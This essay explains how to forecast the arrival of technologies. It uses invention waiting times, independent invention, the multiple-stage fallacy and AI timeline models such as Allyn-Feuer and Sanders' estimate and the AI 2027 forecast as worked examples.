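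### How quickly others reproduced the result

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released its own reasoning model, Kimi 1.5, the same day. DeepSeek let anyone download and build on R1, and charged $2.19 for a million tokens of output, compared with the $60 OpenAI charged for o1. Within four days researchers had put online TinyZero, a small reproduction of the method that Gandhi and colleagues later used for their experiments.

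Aschenbrenner had instead expected secret methods to make the leading companies diverge and to make it much harder for open-source developers to compete. Lambert, by contrast, concluded in Interconnects that a new method rarely keeps a company ahead for long, because the knowledge usually gets out through a proof of concept or a leak.

OpenAI's rivals caught up in four months, which they could not have done if reasoning models had required a rare material or a machine that only OpenAI owned. They evidently had nearly everything already, and lacked mainly the knowledge that large-scale reinforcement learning would work and some details of how to do it. Four months probably understates how long they would have taken on their own, because OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, which made it much safer to spend money on it.

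Some followers could skip conditions that the leaders had to meet. DeepSeek reported that training smaller existing models on reasoning generated by R1 worked very well, whereas large-scale reinforcement learning on a small model took enormous computing power and might still give worse results. Producing the first good reasoning required a strong base model and a working method of reinforcement learning, but developers with neither could then train useful reasoning models on that output.

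## How long outcomes wait once their conditions are met

DeepSeek's researchers knew that somebody had already built a reasoning model. People who attempt something for the first time don't know that it can be done, and they usually need longer. A historian can estimate how much longer by comparing the date of an invention with the earliest date somebody could have made it. Records usually show when an invention appeared, but the earliest possible date is a judgement about something that never happened.

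### Potter's 190 inventions

In 2026 Brian Potter, who writes about the history of construction and manufacturing, set out to make this judgement for 190 inventions. He asked Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic, how early somebody could have built each one. His rules specified the team that would make the attempt, gave it five years, and allowed it one simple precursor that did not yet exist. The inventions are apparently those from 1800 to 1970 that he had taken a year earlier from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions.

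For 166 of the inventions, Claude gave the earliest date at which success was plausible and a later date by which it would have been straightforward. The real invention came within 50 years of the earliest plausible date in 64 per cent of cases, after 50 to 100 years in 18 per cent, and after more than a century in the other 18 per cent. Measured from the later date, 90 per cent arrived within 50 years. Many of the long waits therefore include decades in which a good team might have succeeded but could easily have failed.

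The economist Alex Tabarrok calls inventions that people could have made much earlier "ideas behind their time". In *Ideas Behind Their Time*, on the blog Marginal Revolution, he identifies the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete as the most delayed inventions in Potter's results, with the Jacquard loom and canning less delayed. He finds it reassuring that most useful technologies appeared fairly soon after they became possible. But "fairly soon" here means within roughly a working lifetime, and most people who want a forecast want to know whether something will happen in five years or in forty.

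### How far to trust the dates

Potter checked the accuracy of Claude's answers, but nobody can compare an earliest plausible date with the true one, because there is no record of what a team would have done if it had tried. The share of waits longer than a century is also uncertain, because 24 inventions have no dates. If all of them had waited that long, the share would be 28 per cent instead of 18.

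Potter also chose to ignore whether an invention would have been useful at the earlier date, which makes some waits look stranger than they were. René Laennec made the first stethoscope in 1816 by rolling up some paper, and any European doctor could have done that centuries before. But doctors had little reason to listen closely to a chest until physicians began to connect such signs with damage to particular organs by dissecting patients who had died. A forecaster who counts usefulness as a condition would date the start of the wait much later than Claude did.

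Claude also estimated its dates with hindsight, which could bias them in either direction. Histories of an invention tend to emphasize the last condition to be met, so a model trained on them may treat that condition as indispensable and make the wait too short. It may also underestimate how hard the solution was to find, because its training data already contained the solution, and so make the wait too long.

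Claude's answer on the aeroplane shows how much the estimated wait depends on what counts as a condition. Claude said that flight needed an engine with enough power for its weight, and that such engines appeared in about 1880, so a team could have flown by the late 1880s, some fifteen years before the Wrights. This treats the engine as the last condition to be met. But Claude attributed the delay until 1903 to the difficulty of control, which Wilbur Wright had called the main problem left. If nobody could control an aeroplane in the late 1880s, control was also a condition, and it had not yet been met.

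Claude's answer still makes sense under Potter's rules, which give the imaginary team five years. The Wrights went from their first glider that could carry a man to powered flight in about three, so learning to control the machine can count as part of the work rather than as a condition. But then, for most of the fifteen years, nobody was working on the right problem in the right way. If control counts as a condition instead, the wait almost disappears, because the Wrights flew with an engine about a year after they had a glider they could steer. A forecaster who uses waiting times from Potter's study therefore has to list conditions as he did, leaving out whatever a capable team could be expected to solve within five years.

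The date when engines became light enough is also open to dispute. At the rate of improvement that Chanute reported, the lightest steam engines would have reached 20 pounds per horsepower only in about 1895. If flight needed an engine that light, the wait was about eight years.

### What independent inventors add

Simultaneous invention provides evidence that doesn't require imagining a different past. If two people independently make the same thing within a few months, after centuries in which nobody did, something they both relied on has probably become available recently. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases of independent discovery or invention, including the calculus, which Newton and Leibniz both developed, and the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray submitted patent filings within hours of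 each other. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and does not depend on any one inventor.

Their cases vary in quality. One pairs Archimedes with Simon Stevin, who worked on hydrostatics about 1,800 years later. Another lists five people for ether anaesthesia, though two of them, both in London, had heard about an operation in Boston a few weeks earlier. A third lists Samuel Langley alongside the Wrights for the flying machine, although his full-sized machine never flew.

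The economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that even a perfect list of independent inventions would not show how often they happen, because it would leave out discoveries made only once. He looks instead at studies that count both kinds. In 1966 Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics, and 1.2 per cent said that somebody had already beaten them to their current project. If they were on average halfway through, about 2.5 per cent of projects would be beaten before they were finished. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied a database that receives almost every protein structure biologists work out, and found independent duplicates for 2.9 per cent of proteins. At the US patent office, disputes over who had invented something first affected only about 0.02 per cent of successful applications.

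Clancy uses these rates to estimate how long an idea would have to wait if its discoverer gave up. If somebody else has a chance *h* of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody has after *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. The chance that an idea is still unpublished after 20 years is therefore 67 per cent if *h* is 2 per cent, and 54 per cent if *h* is 3 per cent. But important problems attract more people. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If *h* is 10 per cent for an important idea, the chance that it is still unpublished after 20 years falls to 12 per cent. Clancy chose the 10 per cent as an illustration, but the difference between important and ordinary ideas appears in several of the studies he reviews.

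Potter's earlier count, *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), covers only important inventions. He found more than one plausibly independent effort behind 105 of about 190 inventions. For 72 of the 190 or so (38 per cent), more than one effort succeeded or nearly did. Neither share varied much between types of invention, and the share with more than one effort was about as high in the twentieth century as in the nineteenth.

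The 72 cases are better evidence than the other 33 that conditions were in place, because the 33 include failed attempts and designs that nobody built. In 1926 Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a device much like a transistor, but he almost certainly could not have built a working one with the materials of the time. Between 1786 and 1831 inventors in England and Scotland made more than 30 attempts at a mechanical reaper. A forecaster in 1790 could have seen that people badly wanted the machine, but would have been wrong to conclude from the inventors' efforts that it was close.

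Near-ties between inventors are also evidence of how long inventions wait. If an invention had a steady 2 per cent chance of arriving each year, a second inventor would succeed within a year of the first only about one time in fifty. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented integrated circuits in 1959, and Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented light bulbs in 1880. Such ties suggest that the annual chance was far above 2 per cent by then, though historians are more likely to remember close races.

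### Why this does not make inventions inevitable

The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. The attention condition is hard to meet, and a list of parts and materials does not include it.

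Even a high rate of multiple invention is compatible with many missed inventions. Suppose that the number of people who independently arrive at each possible invention follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of unconnected events. If the average is *λ*, the chance that exactly *k* people make the invention is

e^(−*λ*) *λ*ᵏ / *k*!.

With *λ* at 0.9, 38 per cent of the inventions that are made have two or more inventors, the same share as in Potter's count. But 41 per cent of all possible inventions have none, and a historian who studied only existing inventions would miss them.

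The 41 per cent figure is only illustrative, because real discoveries do not follow a Poisson distribution. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) examined four collections of multiple discoveries, including Merton's 264 cases and a later set of 1,434. In each collection, a few discoveries had far more independent discoverers than a Poisson distribution would produce. This fits Clancy's view that some problems attract many researchers while most attract very few.

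Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable, even if funding and infrastructure affect how and when they happen. They define multiple discovery loosely, grouping papers together if each displaces the same earlier paper in later scientists' citations. For example, they treat the double helix of DNA as an independent discovery by Watson and Crick and by Franklin and Gosling, although Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's results before they finished their model.

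The inevitability claim is also hard to refute. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes Merton calling his own hypothesis "apparently incorrigible". He held that every discovery is potentially a multiple, so one with a single discoverer can count as a race that ended when the winner published. To test this, researchers need communities that could not read each other's work, and the Cold War partly provided them. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck for 20 years on a problem that nobody he asked in the United States could solve, then learned that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems. Americans had presumably had the means to do the same work for much of that time. Rediscoveries decades apart, like that of Mendel's laws of heredity, are also a problem for the theory. *What's in a name?*, an article on one such case in biochemistry,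 notes that the theory does not explain them.

Clancy thinks the ideas most at risk are those whose importance people recognise only afterwards, since few researchers are looking for them. Potter found many cases of multiple inventors even on a list that included some inventions of this kind, such as electrical induction, but he considers this weak evidence because he did not separate those inventions from the rest.

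### When a long wait needs explaining

After asking why the bicycle took so long, Crawford addressed the general question in *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* He measures the delay only from when an invention is both technically possible and commercially viable. Technical possibility covers scientific knowledge, components, materials and manufacturing methods. Commercial viability means that somebody can make a practical version at a price people will pay.

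Once the conditions for an invention are met, somebody has to have the idea, be free to pursue it, find money and help, and work through the failures. Crawford expects this to take less time when more people and money go into research, when researchers communicate faster, when the market is larger, and when custom does not discourage the work. He therefore considers a wait of many years normal for a recent invention, several decades for one in the eighteenth or nineteenth century, and centuries for anything earlier. It does not surprise him that more than 50 years separated Thomas Newcomen's steam engine from James Watt's, that penicillin took more than a decade to go from a discovery in mould to a drug, or that ride-hailing apps came several years after the first popular smartphones. He also does not look for a special reason why a product with a small market, such as the wheeled suitcase,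 came late.

Crawford says he cannot immediately think of a gap that the model fails to explain. One of his readers saw this as a weakness, since anyone can attribute a delay to social context after the fact. The model is more convincing when it leads to a specific missing condition with a date. For example, Crawford used to wonder why navies had no flag-based messaging system until the late 1700s. The historian Anton Howes then showed that sailors needed telescopes on board to read distant flags, so the conditions were met much later than Crawford had assumed.

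The late arrival of the flying shuttle, a device that carries thread across a loom, is harder to explain. The shuttle dates from 1733, and Howes concluded, according to Crawford's own collection of late ideas on Roots of Progress, that no technological, economic, legal or social barrier had prevented it from being invented earlier. Cloth had one of the largest markets in the world, so a lack of customers cannot explain the delay. Either Howes missed a condition or weavers went without a useful and feasible device for a very long time.

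Anaesthesia came very late, and to several people at nearly the same time. Chemists had known how to make ether since the sixteenth century. Crawford Long, a doctor in Georgia, operated with it in 1842, and William Morton demonstrated it in Boston in 1846 without knowing of Long's work. Two independent successes within four years would be a remarkable coincidence if nothing had changed for three centuries. More probably something had changed recently, such as the habit of inhaling ether for amusement, which gave Long the idea. When several people succeed at nearly the same time after a very long wait, it suggests that the forecaster's list of conditions is missing one.

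### Turning the record into a range

The range depends first on which event the forecaster is predicting. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks estimates that new research ideas take 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and that software typically takes another 20 years or more to spread widely once it is a well-engineered product. These are rules of thumb from his own experience, and some technologies move faster. Reasoning models, for example, went from the first chain-of-thought results to a public release in under three years. But a forecaster who wants to predict widespread use cannot estimate the wait from a record of first successes, such as Potter's.

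A simple way to use such a record is to convert it into the annual chance that the outcome arrives if it has not already. The table shows what three such chances imply.

| Annual chance | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 33% | 64% |
| 4.5% | 21% | 37% | 60% | 90% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% | 99% |

The 2 per cent rate reproduces Potter's result for the earliest plausible date, and the 4.5 per cent rate reproduces his result for the date when success would have been straightforward. Clancy uses the 10 per cent rate as an illustration for an important idea.

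Even if the forecaster has the right rate, the range of likely waiting times is wide. At 2 per cent a year, the outcome has a one-in-ten chance of arriving within about 5 years and a one-in-ten chance of taking more than 114. At 10 per cent, those times are about 1 year and 22 years. With any constant rate, the longer time is about 22 times the shorter, so a forecaster would need to know much more than the rate to give a single date.

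A constant rate also underestimates how many waits are very long. At 2 per cent a year, 13 per cent of inventions would take more than a century, but Potter found that 18 per cent did. In his results the rate falls from about 2 per cent a year in the first 50 years to about 1.4 per cent in the next 50. A fall like this is expected if the list mixes inventions that many people were pursuing with others that hardly anyone was, because the sought-after ones arrive first and those left are mostly difficult or neglected. If the wait for an outcome has already been much longer than seemed likely, forecasters should lower their estimate of its annual chance and look again for a missing condition, rather than call it overdue.

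Crawford's factors help in choosing a rate. Nearly all the factors pointed to a short wait for reasoning models in 2024, because several rich companies were competing for an enormous market. A nineteenth-century rate would have been far too low for these models, but it would be more appropriate for an idea that interests only a few people, even today. Since nobody has measured how much each factor changes the rate, it is safer to calculate the range with two or three rates than with one.

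The rates in the table are probably too high for an outcome that nobody has yet achieved, because Potter's list includes only inventions that somebody eventually made. Suppose ten inventions all became possible in 1920, and by 1970 people had made six of them, after an average wait of 20 years. A list of successes compiled in 1970 would include only those six. But the other four had already waited 50 years each, so the average for all ten must be at least 32 years. If every invention had the same constant chance of arriving each year, the best estimate of the average wait would be the total years waited divided by the number of successes, or 320 ÷ 6, which is about 53 years.

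Potter's list, like every list of multiple inventions, leaves out things that people could have made but have not. To correct for this, a forecaster has to search for such things and count how many years each has been possible. They are hard to identify, because nobody has thought of some of them, and others may look possible only because nobody has noticed the condition they still lack. Even if the search finds none, the forecaster should raise the upper end of the range and leave some probability that the outcome will never happen.

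## Combining the conditions into a probability and a date

After judging each condition and choosing a rate for the wait, a forecaster must combine these estimates into a single probability that the outcome will occur by a stated date. The usual first step is to multiply the probabilities of the conditions, but a mistake about how the conditions depend on one another can change the answer tenfold.

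### Multiplying conditions that depend on each other

For three conditions *A*, *B* and *C*, the correct product is

P(*A* and *B* and *C*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) × P(*C* given *A* and *B*).

This is the chain rule of probability. Its last term is the chance of *C* given that *A* and *B* have already come true, which may be very different from the chance of *C* as things look today.

Suppose an army will switch to battery-powered trucks only if batteries become light enough, quick enough to charge and cheap enough, and a forecaster gives each of these conditions a 50 per cent chance of being met by 2035. If the conditions depend on three unrelated pieces of research, the chance of meeting all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent. But if they all depend on whether one new battery chemistry works, either all three will be met or none will. If the batteries are light enough, the other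 two conditions are certain to be met, so the chance of meeting all three is 0.5 × 1 × 1, or 50 per cent.

A forecaster who does not know how the conditions depend on each other can still set limits on the chance that they all hold. It cannot be higher than the chance of the least likely condition, or lower than 100 per cent minus the sum of the conditions' chances of failing. Three conditions at 90 per cent therefore have a joint chance of between 70 and 90 per cent, while three at 50 per cent could have any joint chance from zero to 50. Dependence matters much more when several conditions are in doubt than when all of them are nearly certain.

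### Silver's six stages

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He listed six stages that Trump would have to survive, from an early "free-for-all" through the Iowa and New Hampshire votes to an "endgame". According to an extract in Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015), he expected the party to go to extraordinary lengths in the endgame to avoid nominating someone so unreliable and hard to elect. He gave Trump at best an even chance of surviving each stage, and six even chances multiply to about 1.6 per cent.

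Trump won the nomination, but that alone does not prove Silver wrong, because events with a 2 per cent chance sometimes happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed to a better test, which compares Silver's figures with prediction markets partway through the race. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance that he would pass the other two, while prediction markets put his chance at 75 per cent.

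Yudkowsky named the error the "multiple-stage fallacy" and gave three reasons for it. People fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier stages had gone well. They treat some stages as necessary when they can be bypassed. And they are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100 per cent, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages. He recommended that nobody use the method at all.

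An invented example shows how much the failure to learn from earlier stages can matter. Suppose there was a 10 per cent chance that Trump's support was solid, in which case he would pass any stage with a probability of 95 per cent. Otherwise it was fragile, and he would pass any stage with a probability of 45 per cent. His chance at the first stage is then 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.45, which is 50 per cent, just as Silver had it. But each success is evidence that his support is solid, so his chances improve as he goes on:

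| Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing, given that he passed all the earlier ones | 50% | 55% | 62% | 71% | 79% | 86% |

These probabilities multiply to 8 per cent, five times the original product. Once he has passed four stages, his chance of passing the other two is 68 per cent, not far from the markets' estimate.

By early January, Silver was giving Trump better odds than his own chain of stages implied. Morris (2016), in *Fortune*, reports that Silver put Trump's chances at 12 or 13 per cent. At most two of the six stages were over by then, so a 50 per cent chance at each remaining stage would have given no more than about 6 per cent. In his post-mortem that May, which the MetaFilter thread *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes, Silver said that 2 per cent had been too low and that 10 or 15 per cent would have been entirely appropriate.

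The neuroscientist and poll analyst Sam Wang gives a different explanation in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (2016). He says that the data had pointed towards Trump for a long time and that Silver went beyond them without a real statistical model. If he is right, a 50% chance was too low from the first stage on, and multiplying the chances correctly would not have fixed the forecast.

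Reluctance to use extreme probabilities can make the combined estimate too low even when the stages are independent. If an event is 90 per cent likely and a forecaster splits it into ten equally likely stages, each stage needs a probability of about 99 per cent. A forecaster who never goes above 95 per cent will give the event at most a 60 per cent chance. People who have read about overconfidence may be especially prone to this error, because they have learned to distrust figures like 99 per cent.

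Defenders of the method reply that the chain rule is a theorem. If every stage is necessary and every probability is conditional on the earlier stages succeeding, the product is correct however many stages there are. They attribute the errors to people treating optional stages as required and failing to revise later probabilities for earlier success. They are right about the mathematics. Yudkowsky's advice is about what people do in practice, so a forecaster can accept both and check the product before trusting it.

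One such check is to divide the combined probability by the probability of a single condition. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six conditions and got a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Molly Hickman (2024) recounts in *How Not To Predict The Future* that he later noticed he had put 65 per cent on sufficiently advanced AI arriving by then. Dividing 5 by 65 gives about 8 per cent, so his estimates implied that, once such systems existed, there would be about a 92 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. He did not expect to feel that confident when facing them, and he decided that his 5 per cent was too low.

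### Ten steps to 0.4 per cent

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is probably the most thorough use of the method on AI. It was an entry in a 2023 essay contest held by Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Cotra worked. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the probability that by 2043 AI would do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labor. They took this to require AI systems already deployed on a large scale, and robots for the physical jobs. They estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded.

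| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running the equivalent of one person costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent good, cheap robots and build them in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
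| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI does not itself cause a delay, for example by warning people to slow down | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The contest's judges had put the chance at between about 10 and 45 per cent. If each of the ten steps had an 80 per cent chance, the product would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, just inside the judges' range. Reaching 45 per cent would take an average of about 92 per cent a step. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds". Elsewhere in the essay they group the same events into seven steps, which at 80 per cent each would give 21 per cent. Regrouping the steps cannot change the real probability, so 80 per cent is not a neutral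 default for an uncertain step.

The cost step lowers the combined probability the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and thought it 80 per cent likely that AGI would need between a ten-thousandth of that and ten thousand times as much. They judged 2023 hardware to be about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain, and expected it to improve by a factor of 100 at most. Hardware would then still be at least 1,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain, so AGI would be cheap enough only if it needed less than a thousandth of the brain's computing. If the estimates of AGI's needs follow a bell curve over powers of ten, the chance of that is about 17 per cent, close to their figure of 16 per cent.

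Cotra's report, however, used about 10¹⁵ operations a second for the brain. Centring the curve on that figure raises the chance for this step to nearly 80 per cent and the overall chance to about 2 per cent. The chance for the chips step should also rise, because systems that need less computing need fewer chips. Much of the dispute over the 0.4 per cent is therefore about how many operations a second the brain performs, which nobody has measured.

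Some of the ten steps look different in late 2026. Reasoning models and their results in mathematics make the algorithms step look more likely, though nobody has shown that the same methods extend to nearly all work. Reasoning models also bear on the learning step. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought many skills take people years to learn because the feedback comes one attempt after another, and that AI would need to practise in simulation or in parallel. Reinforcement learning makes this possible wherever a program can check the answer, since a model can make thousands of attempts at once. It helps much less with work like running a company, where results take years to appear.

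The price of reasoning models gives some evidence on the cost step. In January 2025 DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens of R1's output. Aschenbrenner puts human thought at 100 tokens a minute, so an hour of thinking is 6,000 tokens, which would cost about 1.3 cents at that price. A system that used a thousand times as many tokens as a person would cost about $13 an hour. R1 could not do most jobs, so its price does not complete the step, but it suggests that useful mental work can take far less computing than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders supposed.

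There is less reason to change the estimate for robots. Driverless cars work well in the cities where they operate, but robots can still do only short tasks when they handle unfamiliar objects. The data centres being built make rapid growth in chips and power more plausible, although the amount AGI would need is as uncertain as before.

None of the five derailments had stopped AI development by October 2026. A short pause at one company would count only if it delayed AGI past 2043. If the risk were spread evenly over the years to 2043, avoiding them so far would raise the chance of avoiding all five from 38 to about 45 per cent. The increase should probably be smaller, since Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect war and regulation to become more likely as AGI approaches.

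For instance, a forecaster might now give 80 per cent to the algorithms, 60 to fast learning, 50 to cost, 60 to chips and power, and 45 to avoiding the derailments, while leaving robots at 60 per cent. The product is about 4 per cent, ten times the original estimate but still well below the judges' range.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the charge of a multiple-stage fallacy. They say they chose steps general enough to cover every plausible route and adjusted their estimates to account for success at earlier steps. For example, they expect companies to build chip factories and power stations much faster than today if the world is on its way to AGI, but they also expect other countries to feel threatened and governments to intervene. Early success made Trump's later stages easier, but progress toward AGI makes some later steps harder, so accounting for earlier success does not always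 raise the product of the probabilities.

Their answer is weaker on two of the points. One is fast learning, because copying may substitute for it. Every surgeon needs more than a decade of training, but developers could train an AI system for that long once and then copy it. A slow learner could therefore take over a great deal of work by 2043 if its training began early enough, although it would not meet the contest's definition, which requires AI that people can train quickly.

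The risk from a depression also depends on when the technical steps succeed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a severe depression happens once in 200 years, a chance of about 10 per cent in 20 years, and that half of such depressions would delay AGI beyond 2043, which gives their 5 per cent risk. But if all the technical steps succeeded by 2033, a later depression could not delay them, and an earlier one might delay AGI by a few years, but not past 2043.

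### Adding up too many routes

When an outcome can come about by several routes, the forecaster multiplies the conditions within each route and then combines the routes. If the routes are independent and have chances *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…

If two routes each need three independent conditions, and each condition has a 50 per cent chance of being met, then each route has a 12.5 per cent chance of succeeding and there is a 23 per cent chance that at least one does. If the routes share one condition, the chance that at least one succeeds drops to 22 per cent.

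Forecasters can overdo this. In September 2022 Hickman had to forecast whether Xi Jinping would still be general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party at the end of the year. She considered that he might die, retire, take a different title or lose a power struggle. She gave each a small probability and calculated a 72 per cent chance that none would happen. The average forecaster on the platform said 94 per cent, and Xi kept the post.

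If each way Xi could leave office had a 1 per cent chance, it would take 33 of them to bring his chance of staying down to 72 per cent. Hickman says she had not considered how easy it is to invent such possibilities, or how hard it is to estimate very small probabilities. A forecaster who gives 1 per cent to an event that deserves 0.01 per cent has made it a hundred times too likely. Reluctance to give extreme probabilities therefore makes the combined estimate too high when any one of several routes is enough, whereas it makes the estimate too low when every stage must happen. Hickman had also treated the possibilities as independent, although Xi could not both retire and be overthrown.

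The choice between stages and routes can itself largely determine the resulting probability. Carlsmith's model has one path to catastrophe, and people are safe if any step on it fails. The forecaster Eli Lifland observed that a model could as easily have many paths to catastrophe and only a few to safety, and would probably give a much higher probability of catastrophe.

Hickman estimated the same risk with two models. She got 16.1 per cent with Carlsmith's six conditions and 1.7 per cent with four that her colleague Jonathan Mann had proposed (motive, means, opportunity, and all three coming together). She advises forecasters to try several models, average the results with more weight on the better ones, and then trust their instincts. It helps to check the models for contradictions before averaging. In Mann's model, Hickman gave AI only a 10 per cent chance of having the capability to cause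 a catastrophe, which is inconsistent with a 16.1 per cent chance of causing one, so at least one of her estimates needed to change.

### From conditions to dates

Forecasting a date also requires knowing whether people can work on the conditions at the same time. If they can, the date is when the last condition is met. If each piece of work has to wait for the one before, the forecaster adds up the durations.

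Suppose three conditions remain, and each has a constant annual chance of being met, with a median wait of five years.

| How the conditions are related | Median time until all three hold |
|---|---|
| One breakthrough settles all three | 5 years |
| Separate teams work on them in parallel | About 11 years |
| Work on each begins only when the one before is finished | About 19 years |

In the parallel case, the chance that all three conditions hold by a given date is the product of their separate chances, so it reaches 50 per cent only when each has reached about 79 per cent. Forecasters who take the latest of the three medians will therefore expect the outcome too early. In the sequential case, adding the medians gives 15 years, which is also too short. A wait can run far beyond its median but cannot be shorter than zero, so long waits raise the total more than short ones lower it.

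The wait between the last condition being met and the outcome arriving is one more step in the sequence. Suppose the conditions have a 50 per cent chance of being in place at the start of 2028, a 30 per cent chance of being completed at the start of 2033, and a 20 per cent chance of still being incomplete in 2038. If the outcome then has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, its chance of arriving before 2038 is 65 per cent in the first case, which leaves ten years, and 41 per cent in the second, which leaves five. The overall chance is 0.5 × 65% + 0.3 × 41%, or about 45 per cent, though the conditions are 80 per cent likely to be met by then.

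A prominent sequential forecast accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) asked when a company would have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, and do it 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of the system for every human engineer, using 5 per cent of its computing power.

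Their "benchmarks and gaps" model starts from the date when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, with eight hours for each task. They listed the gaps such a system would still have and estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, it would take to fill each one. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
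|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large and complex bodies of code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without feedback from outside | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that affect each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to leading AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Low cost and high speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians, in months | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

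Each milestone is by definition harder than the one before, so a system has to reach them in order. The model draws a random size for every gap between milestones and adds up the gaps, thousands of times, instead of just adding the medians. It makes large gaps tend to occur together, because whatever makes one ability hard to achieve may make the others hard too. This correlation leaves the average total unchanged but makes very short and very long totals more common. The model also shortens the later gaps to allow for the help AI will be giving researchers by then.

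Lifland's median was December 2028, with an 80 per cent interval from December 2025 to some time after 2050. When he allowed for influences outside the model, such as politics and the economy, his median was 2030. A month later he revised the model, and its median moved to March 2030.

FutureSearch's median was 2033. Dan Schwarz, who worked on its estimates, explains in *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast* that the largest disagreement was over feedback. Developers train current systems on tasks they can check quickly. If a software project takes people six months, he argues, producing training examples or verifying the results may take about as long. He also notes that developers might close some of the gaps in parallel. The small entries for overlapping skills, such as handling several projects, already partly allow for this.

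The best-known criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2025), who held that most of the objections still applied after Lifland's revision. Among other things, it criticised the assumption about how fast AI moves on to longer tasks. Lifland gave a 45 per cent chance, and Jurkovic 40, that each doubling in task length would take 10 per cent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes three months, infinitely many doublings would take 3 ÷ 0.1, or 30 months, so AI would be able to do tasks of unlimited length after two and a half years.

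This strange property has only a modest effect on the benchmarks and gaps model. The middle values of Lifland's ranges imply about five doublings, from just under 3 hours to about 90 hours. These take 15 months at a steady pace and about 12 if each doubling is shorter than the last. The assumption matters much more in a simpler model that he and Jurkovic published alongside it, because that model extends the trend further.

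Titotal also objected that the dates Lifland and Jurkovic gave for AI matching people on RE-Bench, the start of the sequence, did not fit their own trend for task length. They accepted this and agreed that it might be better to leave RE-Bench out. When a forecast adds durations to a starting date, an error in that date moves every later date by the same amount.

A list of gaps can also be too short, since people often discover what a system lacks only after it has passed the tests they had thought of. The "anything else" row is meant to allow for this. FutureSearch put nearly 15 months there, mainly because its forecasters expected teams of AI agents to have trouble communicating and setting priorities.

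### What experiments say about splitting a question

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, had 280 people estimate ten quantities. Some guessed each quantity directly, while others estimated its parts, which the experimenters then multiplied. Splitting the question reduced the error for five of the six large quantities. Direct guesses at the number of car accidents in the United States each year were typically wrong by a factor of 93, and estimates from parts by a factor of less than 2. For the world's wheat harvest, the error fell from a factor of 46 to a factor of 7.

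Splitting the question into parts made the estimates worse for three of the four small quantities. The typical error for the number of people who moved from Argentina to the United States each year rose from a factor of 5 to a factor of 47. The parts of that question were no easier to estimate than the whole, and their errors were not independent. MacGregor and Armstrong note that if two factors are both 20 per cent too high, their product is 44 per cent too high. MacGregor's later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, also warns about correlated errors and recommends splitting mainly for very uncertain quantities.

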